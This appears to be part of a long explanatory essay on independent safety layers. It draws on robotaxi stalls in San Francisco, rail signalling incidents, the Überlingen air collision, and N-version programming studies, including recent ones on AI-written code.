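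The 7,000 successful crossings are less clear support for Riggs than they seem, because some of them happened after a remote employee had confirmed that the car could go. Waymo has not published how many crossings were confirmed this way or how often an employee told a car to wait. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the check prevented crashes or only caused delay.

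Koopman argues instead that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble, which would have kept the human check and reduced the demand on it. The company could also have had more staff ready. Suspending service loses rides and extra staff cost money, whereas removing the check saves money, so Waymo has a commercial reason to prefer removal even if all three would work equally well.

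Stopping is safe when one car is uncertain at one junction, but hundreds of stopped cars can block an ambulance. This is a real drawback of approval steps that depend on a limited number of people, and any comparison of safety layers has to include it. The cars still drove much more smoothly when the traffic lights were working, and Waymo claims 88 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, which still has its signals. The stoppages therefore don't show that the cars would have been safer without traffic lights.

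The blackout suggests what a signal-free intersection would have to withstand, though it does not test one, because the cars did not coordinate with one another. An intersection manager without backup power would shut down along with the streetlights, and under Dresner and Stone's protocol every vehicle would then wait indefinitely for a reservation. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' managerless protocol would do better because it needs only the radios in the vehicles. Coordinating cars might also have cleared the jams that Smith describes. But a human driver or a fire crew would still need a rule that did not depend on radio, and the four-way stop is the obvious candidate.

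### New rules and further jams in 2026

A California law that passed in 2024 and took effect in July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes of an official request. During the blackout, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the hotline. Another was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first asked companies to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue.

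Just after those rules took effect, crowds leaving the Fourth of July fireworks caused another jam. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor then asked for statewide standards. In a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he cited reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency workers "did not work as designed". Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November after cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

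Neither of these later jams began with a signal failure. The update for dark signals may therefore work well without solving the wider problem that many cars with the same software can get stuck in the same conditions at the same time.

A second state law, signed in September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), addresses the shortage of remote help. From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the peak number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in their own planning, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. If a failure affects a whole fleet, they must tell local authorities where the cars are and send technicians to any that cannot be recovered remotely. Blocking emergency responders for more than 30 minutes can bring a penalty of up to $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

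The law thus keeps the human layer and is meant to make it large enough. But it excuses companies from responding immediately when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off their cars. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, which could cause such a failure.

### Philadelphia's stop signs

Persaud, Hauer and colleagues (1997), in *Crash Reductions Related to Traffic Signal Removal in Philadelphia*, studied 199 intersections where the city had replaced traffic lights with stop signs on every approach. Most were junctions of one-way streets with too little traffic to justify a signal. The researchers estimated that crashes fell by about 24 percent.

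A simple count of crashes before and after would have been misleading. Crash numbers at a single junction are small and vary by chance, and a city is more likely to remove a signal from a junction that has recently had few crashes. Such a junction will probably have more crashes in the following years whatever the city does, an effect called regression to the mean. Persaud and colleagues dealt with this by using an empirical Bayes method, which estimates how many crashes would have happened if the signal had stayed:

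expected crashes = w × (average at similar junctions) + (1 − w) × (crashes counted at this junction)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the junction's own record contains less information. Suppose a junction had no crashes in three years, similar junctions averaged three, and w is 0.5. The expected number of crashes for the next three years is then 1.5. If the city removes the signal and one crash happens in those three years, crashes have risen from zero according to the simple count but fallen from 1.5 according to the better estimate.

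The improvement probably came from lower speeds. A driver with a green light may cross at full speed and hit someone who has run the red, but an all-way stop makes everyone slow down. Pedestrian crashes also seem to have fallen, by a little under a fifth, though there were too few of them to rule out chance.

This is good evidence that removing a signal is sometimes justified, since at quiet junctions a traffic light may be less safe than a cheaper device. But Philadelphia replaced its signals with stop signs, which are also a human-legible safety layer. Stop signs are even more independent than signals in some respects, because they have no software, need no power and cannot be hacked over a network. A city that installed radio coordination and put up no signs would be making a very different change.

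The result also depends on the amount of traffic. During the blackout, San Francisco's drivers followed nearly the same rule without the signs, but the junctions included major streets, and police had to step in. The Philadelphia study did not cover the busy junctions where all-way stops work badly and where coordination is expected to save the most time.

### Streets without signals or signs

Shared-space designs go further than Philadelphia did, removing traffic lights, most signs and often the kerb. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians have to work out who goes first by watching one another. The Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman, who developed the approach, argued that people drive more carefully when they have to decide for themselves what to do. In a sense, road users here coordinate without machines, through eye contact, gestures and changes of speed.

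The best-known example is the Laweiplein, a junction in the Dutch town of Drachten that carries about 22,000 vehicles a day. According to figures widely reported at the time, it had 36 crashes in the four years before the town removed the lights and two in the two years after, a fall from nine a year to one. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a drop. But the town also turned the crossroads into a roundabout, and roundabouts are known to reduce crashes by slowing vehicles and removing most right-angle conflicts. This one junction therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the signals.

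Evidence from Britain is less favourable to pedestrians. For *Shared Space: Research, Policy and Problems*, Moody and Melia (2014) filmed and surveyed people at a shared-space junction on a former ring road in Ashford, Kent. Most pedestrians went out of their way to avoid the shared area, usually gave way to vehicles, and had felt safer with the old layout. The British government's *Manual for Streets* (2007) suggests a reason. It advises that shared surfaces are likely to work well when traffic is below about 100 vehicles an hour, because in heavier traffic pedestrians treat the vehicles' path as a road to be crossed. Drivers then have priority in practice, even without a sign.

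Blind and partially sighted people object more strongly to shared space. They cannot make eye contact with a driver, and many use the kerb to tell where the pavement ends. At a signal-controlled crossing, they can use a sound or a rotating cone under the control box to know when to cross, but shared space removes these along with the lights. Holmes (2015) collected more than 600 responses about shared space in Britain for *Accidents by Design*. Among people who had used shared space, 63 percent rated the experience as poor, and over a third of all respondents avoided it altogether. Lord Holmes, who is blind, was campaigning against the designs, and people with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages do not describe the whole population.

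Even so, the answers affect how to read the crash figures. If people who feel unsafe stop using a street, crashes can fall without the street becoming any safer for them. A before-and-after study would need to count pedestrians, including disabled pedestrians, as well as crashes. Likewise, a signal-free intersection could have a low crash rate partly because pedestrians have learned to cross elsewhere.

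In 2018 the British government asked local councils to pause new shared-space schemes with level surfaces on busier streets. The request did not cover quiet residential streets, where there are few drivers to negotiate with.

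## Rail and aviation experience with machine coordination

Railways and aviation, unlike roads, have a long record of machines deciding who goes first, and public investigators publish detailed accounts when something goes wrong. Neither industry has made quite the same change as removing the signals from a road intersection. Some railways have removed the signals beside the track but kept a separate check against conflicting routes. Aviation added coordination between aircraft and kept the air traffic controllers.

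### Railways without signals beside the track

On a conventional railway, drivers watch for coloured lights beside the track. Lines with level 2 of the European Train Control System (ETCS) don't need them. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train a maximum speed and a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a specified stretch of track. A screen in the cab shows both to the driver, and equipment on the train enforces the speed limit. A train that receives no new authority has to stop where its old one ends, so losing the radio link causes delay.

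A movement authority resembles a reservation in Dresner and Stone's protocol, but a separate system, the interlocking, limits what the radio block centre can grant. The interlocking checks each requested route against the state of the track and the routes already set for other trains, and rejects any route that conflicts with another. Railways built interlockings from mechanical levers long before they had computers, and ETCS does not replace the interlocking.

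ETCS removes a human-legible layer, since nobody standing by the line can see whether a train has permission to move. It keeps a largely independent layer, a separate system that decides which routes can be set together. The independence is only partial because the radio block centre has to turn a safe route into a correct message. Less legibility is lost than would be on a road, because railway signals are mainly for drivers, who now have a screen.

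### The Cambrian Coast incident

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used ETCS since 2011 as a pilot for Britain's main-line network. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) described a serious failure there in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). In October 2017 the coastal route had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings where trains had to approach slowly so that people could see them in time.

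Just after 11 pm on 19 October, a train requested a piece of track that it had already released and that the system had since assigned to another train. The radio block centre restarted, as programmed for such conflicts, and failed safe by issuing no movement authorities in the meantime. But the restart also erased the speed restrictions, because the centre stored them in memory that does not survive a restart.

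A second computer, which managed the restrictions, was supposed to send them again. Before trains could move, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list and then click to release the system. They released it because the screen showed all seven restrictions in force, but the radio block centre had none of them.

The same part of the second computer's program sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the signallers' screen. RAIB concluded that this part had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, so the screen still showed information from before the restart. Watchdogs tested the computer's links to the screen and to the radio block centre every half second, and both links still worked, but no watchdog checked the part of the program that had stopped.

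This was a real control-room case of the misleading dashboard described at the start. The printed list was independent of the software, but comparing it with an outdated screen could not reveal the error. One small clue was that the green flags marking the restrictions all came back together, instead of one by one as they did after a normal restart. The other was an error message that appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

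Three trains ran along the coast the next morning without their drivers reporting a problem. At about 10:02 am, a fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported that the cab display was wrong. Nobody was hurt, but anyone using the crossing would have had much less warning, because a train covers 200 metres in 9 seconds at 80 km/h, compared with 24 seconds at 30 km/h.

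Drivers had to read about speed restrictions in a weekly notice, so they could catch the error without relying on the signalling software. Only one driver in four reported it. A conventional line would also have had warning signs beside the track and magnets between the rails that set off an alarm in the cab. The Cambrian lines had no such signs for temporary restrictions because the cab display was meant to provide the information.

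### Why the signallers' check failed

Railway engineers grade safety equipment from safety integrity level 1 to level 4, the strictest. The Cambrian system had to meet level 4 for speed limits, but the computer that managed temporary restrictions met only level 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. For that to work, the information on the screen had to travel by a different path from the restrictions themselves. Neither specification included this requirement, and RAIB thinks the programmers in Spain were probably unaware of it.

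Ansaldo STS was also supplying a French high-speed line, where it changed the radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in permanent memory. The same change would have prevented the Welsh incident. The company did not consider it necessary in Wales because the signallers were already checking the screen, but that check did not work.

An independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It objected that it had seen no full safety assessment of the restriction software, and rated this objection at its most serious level. It withdrew the objection after receiving a review from the French project, but that review was done before the change to permanent memory.

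RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail, which owns the line, to examine safety-critical software more thoroughly when buying it, to learn more from software failures, and to preserve the data needed to investigate them. Staff restoring the service had overwritten logs that could have confirmed the cause. RAIB asked the supplier to review its design process and find a technical solution that would remove the need for the signallers' check. In the meantime, control-centre staff began verifying the restrictions on a separate data logger after every restart.

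Britain's rail regulator reported on progress in letters that share the investigation's title. ORR (2020) listed the review of the supplier's process as "Implemented", and ORR (2021) did the same for the preservation of data. Stewart (2024) listed the technical solution as "Closed", which means the regulator plans no further action. That status alone does not show that the supplier installed the solution.

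None of the five recommendations was to bring back lineside signals or signs. When RAIB published its report, its chief inspector, Simon French, said that much of the experience with the pilot had been positive, although some incidents were potentially dangerous. The investigation is therefore stronger evidence for independent checks than for visible ones. The interlocking checks routes, so it does not help with a missing speed restriction, and a single fault affected both the layer that was supposed to help and the system it was checking.

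### Virtual coupling

Virtual coupling would take coordination between trains further. Trains would exchange their speeds and braking by radio and run close together, as if a physical coupling joined them. Today a train normally has to be able to stop before the last known position of the train ahead, as if that train were standing still. With virtual coupling, the second train would count on the first one needing some distance to stop as well. Leaving out safety margins, the two gaps are

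ordinary gap = vτ + v² / (2b₂)

coupled gap = vτ + (v² / 2)(1/b₂ − 1/b₁)

where v is the speed of both trains, τ is the delay before the second train brakes, and b₁ and b₂ are the braking rates of the first and second trains. At 160 km/h, with a 2-second delay and both trains braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, the ordinary gap is 1,500 metres and the coupled gap is 89. If the first train brakes at 0.9 and the second manages only 0.6 on wet rails, the coupled gap has to be 638 metres. Most of the benefit therefore depends on knowing how well each train will brake.

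The hardest case is a first train that stops more suddenly than its brakes allow, because it derails or hits something. The ordinary gap protects the second train even then, but with a gap of 89 metres the second train would reach the wreck in two seconds, before its brakes had taken effect. Dresner and Stone's simulated pile-ups began the same way. Cars already follow one another more closely than their full stopping distance, as supporters can point out, but trains carry far more people and cannot steer around an obstacle.

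Virtual coupling would not remove the interlocking either. If two coupled trains take different routes at a junction, the points (the movable rails) have to move and lock after the first train passes and before the second arrives. The second train must be able to stop if the points fail to lock, so the trains would need close to ordinary spacing there.

The safety case for virtual coupling, the documented argument that it is safe enough to use, would have to meet a demanding standard. The ETCS specification that RAIB cites allows system failures to make each train exceed its safe speed or distance at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or once in 500 million hours. Virtual coupling would have to achieve a similar rate while relying on an additional radio link and on predictable braking. Researchers have tested the idea, but as of 2026 no railway appears to use it for regular main-line passenger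 services.

### How two aircraft agree to avoid each other

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart from the ground. If they fail, a device on board called TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, tells the pilots to climb or descend. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio units that also answer controllers' radar, and uses the replies to calculate how soon another aircraft could be dangerously close:

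time remaining = distance / closing speed

At cruising altitude, TCAS warns the pilots about another aircraft 48 seconds before the projected closest approach. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft communicate by data link so that one advisory is to climb and the other is to descend. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its advisory.

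This is agent coordination, but it operates beneath air traffic control and does not replace it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports in a booklet on TCAS that safety studies estimated the system would reduce near mid-air collisions to less than 10 percent of the number without it. The studies also found that TCAS would cause a few near collisions. The system offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as expected.

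Aviation rules do not let authorities treat this coordination as a substitute for controllers. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), quotes the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Authorities must not consider whether aircraft carry collision-avoidance devices when deciding if an area needs air traffic services, and controllers must keep aircraft apart as if the devices did not exist. An airliner whose TCAS has failed may continue flying for up to ten days, because the device is an extra layer.

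### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. One controller was working at two desks with separate radio frequencies while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. He was also handling a delayed Airbus approaching a regional airport.

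Technicians were reorganizing the centre's airspace sectors that night, and their work weakened several safeguards at once:

- The radar display no longer gave a visual warning of conflicts. Nothing at the controller's desk showed that this function was off, and he did not know.
- The radar system no longer automatically matched aircraft on the screen with their flight plans.
- The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off, and the backup telephone system had a fault.

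Planned work caused this common-cause failure. The centre had not assessed the risk in advance or informed neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an independent conflict alert 128 seconds before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. They had no usable way to act on the alert because the rules required them to coordinate with the Zurich controller before contacting aircraft under his control.

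The table shows the final two minutes in Coordinated Universal Time, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | Karlsruhe's system detects the conflict, and its controllers begin trying to call Zurich |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend, but both aircraft start to descend |
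| 21:35:00 | An audible alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody there notices it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev, then gives the wrong direction for the Boeing |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster, and they do |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, but they keep descending |
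| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Another crew member thought the Boeing would pass beneath them.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either layer could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, found that the first TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart. If both crews had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev, on the path it actually flew, would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, slightly more than the normal vertical separation of 1,000 feet.

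TCAS could reverse its advisories if one crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost together, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. Engineers had already developed a software change that would have triggered a reversal, according to Eurocontrol's analysis, and the aircraft would have stayed apart if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed advisory. The FAA booklet reports that a revised standard, approved in 2008, allowed more reversals in such cases, partly because of this collision and a near collision in Japan in 2001.

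### A settled order of authority

The Tupolev's crew did not have clear rules. Their flight manual called following the controller's instructions one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. But it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. ICAO's documents were inconsistent, and one allowed pilots to use their "best judgement". BFU counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident.

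Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it. This is now the rule, though the version in UK law, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, makes an exception if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. According to *ACAS Bulletin 22*, crews must still obey controllers until TCAS issues a resolution advisory, but some had wrongly ignored instructions after receiving only a traffic warning.

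Giving priority to TCAS makes sense because its information is more recent. FlightGlobal reports that controllers' radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly. The Zurich display updated every 12 seconds and would not have shown the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. The controller also had no automatic way to see the TCAS advisories that the pilots were receiving.

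Two later cases show the difference the rule can make. EUROCONTROL (2007) describes an Airbus and a Boeing whose crews both followed TCAS against their controllers' instructions and passed 1,080 feet apart. In another case, reported by the aviation journalist Learmount, a Boeing 767 climbed on a controller's instruction while an Airbus climbed on a TCAS advisory, and they passed with 400 feet of vertical separation. The cases are not a controlled comparison, but the 767's crew repeated the error made at Überlingen. Even after the rule was agreed, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned in a bulletin that crews could read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft.

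Aviation lets two machines, the TCAS collision-avoidance units on a pair of aircraft, overrule a human controller. Supporters of agent coordination can point to this, but TCAS is the independent safety layer, meant for emergencies, and the controller normally manages traffic. Dresner and Stone's intersection reverses this priority by putting the manager above the vehicles' sensors.

### Where the comparison with roads breaks down

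Copying aviation's rule at an intersection would be difficult because the sensors would react to the close calls that the manager plans. TCAS can have priority because controllers normally keep aircraft several miles apart, so an advisory is a sign that something may have gone wrong. The FAA booklet describes earlier collision-avoidance systems that worked in staged tests, but regulators and airlines rejected them because they would have given too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports. The problem is worse at a signal-free intersection. Designers would need either larger gaps between vehicles or a monitor that could distinguish a planned close call from a real emergency.

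Trains and airliners are also few compared with cars. TCAS II was designed to cope with up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles, while a busy city junction can have more than 24 road users within 100 metres. Regulators certify trains, aircraft and their equipment, and professionals operate them under rules that apply to everyone. A road authority cannot assume the same of old cars, cyclists or pedestrians. The Cambrian incident most resembles the road case here, because the people most at risk were members of the public at level crossings, who had no screen or radio.

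Cars have one advantage over aircraft because they can stop. Automated cars might also follow a rule about which instruction takes priority more reliably than the Tupolev's crew did, because manufacturers could build it into the software. But every manufacturer would have to use the same rule. The two airlines involved at Überlingen had trained their crews from different documents.

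## The reliability argument for independent layers, and its critics

Traffic signals, railways and aviation all back up a system that usually works with another that can catch its failures. The case for such defence in depth rests on an argument about probability, which has four premises:

1. Every device, program and person that prevents accidents sometimes fails.
2. If several layers can each stop an accident, it happens only when all of them fail at once.
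3. The layers fail independently, so they seldom fail at once.
4. The layers cause less harm than they prevent.

Adding a layer makes a system safer, and removing one makes it more dangerous, if parts sometimes fail, an accident has to get past every layer, the layers fail independently, and the layers do little harm themselves. Few people dispute the first two conditions. The debate is about whether layers fail independently and how much harm they do.

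### Nuclear plants, chemical works and Swiss cheese

The nuclear industry has written the argument into its design rules. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels of protection. Careful design and construction prevent faults. Control systems correct abnormal operation, and emergency systems take over if that fails. Further measures limit a severe accident inside the plant, and an emergency response protects people outside it. The report calls the independence of these levels "a key element" and says that having several levels does not justify running a plant without one of them.

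By that rule, a road authority could not remove traffic lights just because vehicles coordinate well. It would need another layer to do the same job. But the rule is meant for nuclear plants, where one accident can contaminate a region, and a road junction may not need the same caution. The IAEA report also gives prevention priority over limiting damage, because prevention is generally more effective and predictable. Supporters of coordination could argue that it counts as prevention because it stops conflicts between vehicles.

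Chemical engineers use a more numerical version called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event will start and multiply this by each layer's probability of failing. A layer counts only if it is independent of the event and of the other layers, because otherwise the multiplication is wrong.

The British psychologist James Reason made the idea familiar outside engineering. His *Human error* (2000) contrasted blaming individuals for accidents with examining the system in which they work. In his "Swiss cheese" model, each slice is a defence, the holes are its weaknesses, and harm occurs when the holes line up. As NHS Wales explains it, an error that gets through one hole does not usually cause harm, because other defences lie behind it.

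*Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement for Reason's Swiss cheese model, notes that critics have found the model too simple and too static. The model's main weakness for judging safety layers is that it places the holes at random. Real holes may line up because the same power supply, specification or budget cut caused them.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Take two layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the layer has to act. If they fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in a million:

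0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now let 5 percent of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. The other 95 percent are independent, so the joint rate is

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.0000509

or about 51 in a million. Two layers are still about 20 times better than one, but 51 times worse than the simple multiplication predicts.

The shared cause accounts for 50 of those 51 failures, so a third layer exposed to it would prevent less than one of them. Reducing the shared part from 5 percent to 1 percent would cut the joint rate to 11 in a million. Spending on separate power supplies or data may therefore prevent more failures than spending on extra layers.

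According to the IAEA report, a fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. The San Francisco blackout and the planned work at Überlingen each weakened several safeguards at once.

### Why separately built layers still fail together

Layers can fail together even when they share no parts. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Their reasoning applies to other kinds of layers too.

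Let x be a situation that the layers may face, and let θ(x) be the probability that a layer built in a given way fails in it. Eckhardt and Lee call this function the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it difficulty. If two teams work without any contact, knowing that one team's layer fails in situation x reveals nothing about the other's. The probability that both fail in that situation is therefore

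θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

Nobody knows in advance which situation will occur, so the overall rate is the average over all situations, weighted by how often each one arises. If E stands for this average, a single layer fails at the rate E[θ] and both fail together at the rate E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])²

Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

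joint failure rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two layers' failure rates leaves out the variance in difficulty across situations. Because variance is never negative, multiplication never overstates the joint failure rate, and it is correct only if every situation is equally difficult. When one layer fails, the situation is probably a hard one, so the other layer is more likely to fail too.

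Suppose that each layer fails 10 percent of the time in the hardest 1 percent of situations and never fails otherwise. Its average failure rate is still 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But both layers fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1², or 100 in a million. Of those 100, 1 comes from the squared average and 99 come from the variance in the failure rate across situations.

| Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands | Joint failures per million | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed |
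|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 percent of failures share a cause | 51 | 5.1% |
| All failures in the hardest 1 percent of situations | 100 | 10% |
| Always fail together | 1,000 | 100% |

The effect grows with the number of layers. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail twice in 10,000 runs on average and a majority vote decides the output. Five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes 17 with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

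Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programs get a certain kind of input wrong, a majority vote of three programs fails on it 65 percent of the time, and a vote of five fails 68 percent of the time. This does not happen when any one layer can stop the action by itself, as a conflict monitor can.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a more hopeful extension of the theory, in which two layers come from different methods and so find different situations hard. If A and B are the methods, the joint rate becomes

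E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Covariance measures how much the two kinds of difficulty rise and fall together, and unlike variance it can be negative. If the second layer in the example had trouble with a different 1 percent of situations, the two would never fail together. This is a reason to pair a camera with a detector under the road rather than with another brand of camera. It also helps explain why a conflict monitor is valuable, since a traffic pattern that confuses the controller's software is no harder for the monitor than any other.

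### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The theory leaves open how much difficulty varies in practice. The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only once it had passed 200 random tests.

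They then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

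Some students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Points do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students checked only one of the two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of the code differed, but the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the common faults came from an unclear specification.

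Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of combining several versions of a program, and three of his former students criticized the experiment over the next few years. They argued that the students in the experiment worked too casually, that the acceptance tests were too short, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment at UCLA had found few identical faults.

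In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Their most persuasive evidence is a NASA-led study that one of the critics had helped to carry out. It examined 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

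*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still called the correlation of faults "debatable", though Lyu had been one of the critics. The disagreement is now more about how strongly failures are linked than about whether they are fully independent. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had tested, and said that using several versions might still be worthwhile.

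Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain is not guaranteed for any particular system.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems from several companies in place of students. The systems wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test.

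| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The AI systems wrote better programs than the students on average, but voting helped them much less. It cut their failures to about a third, whereas it cut the students' to less than a tenth. Much of the AI programs' improvement also came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so discarding that program would have achieved most of what voting did. Many of the remaining failures came from the same mistake, which appeared in programs from different companies and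 in different languages. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

### Adding agents is not adding layers

When vehicles or software agents check each other's plans, how much the checks add depends on what information and reasoning the agents share, so a group may have fewer independent safety layers than it seems to. If every agent relies on a position report that is wrong once in 100,000 crossings, the failure rate cannot fall below one in 100,000, whether two agents check the plan or 200. LIDSA's watchdog has this weakness.

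Shared reasoning has a similar effect. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, copying a component also copies its design faults, so all the copies fail on the same demands. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effect in programs written by AI models. Across 224 programming problems and 12 models, groups of three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 percent of the improvement that independence would have allowed. When one model had written every program in a group, the figure was below 30 percent.

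Identical copies can still improve reliability. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair survived 82 percent of the failures that software caused, because many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. Two vehicles with identical software could benefit in the same way if each observed the junction from a different side with its own sensors, but not if both only read the same message.

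According to slides from the IAEA, a nuclear plant needs independence between levels of defence as well as between the duplicate parts within one level, and the first does not replace the second. Applied to coordinating agents, this distinction makes extra agents duplicate parts within the coordination level. They may make coordination more reliable, but a separate level has to work when coordination as a whole fails.

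### How safety layers cause harm

Critics of redundancy also argue that extra layers create new dangers, even when the layers fail independently. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who took part in the same 1980s debates as Reason (*Good and bad reasons*, 2020), argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to intervene. A new safety device adds parts and interactions. One of his examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate installed as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

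Perrow's argument applies to coordination at least as much as to the layers around it. A junction where vehicles pass a quarter of a second apart is complex and leaves almost no time to intervene, whereas a fixed signal separates crossing streams by a simple rule. His argument also supports simple layers over elaborate ones. A diode card adds few interactions, but a monitor that tracks every vehicle and predicts its path could introduce many new faults.

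The political scientist Scott Sagan looked at how people respond to extra layers. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in 2004, he asked whether adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. He described three ways in which it could:

- An added guard may cause a common failure, for instance by helping thieves from the inside.
- Guards may neglect their duties because they expect others to do the work.
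- Managers may take greater risks because they feel well protected.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated these mechanisms, and the results supported two of the three, including common failure. The simulation modelled a simplified security system, so it cannot show how often the mechanisms occur in practice. But the neglect Sagan described resembles what happened on the Cambrian line, where the supplier relied on the signallers' check.

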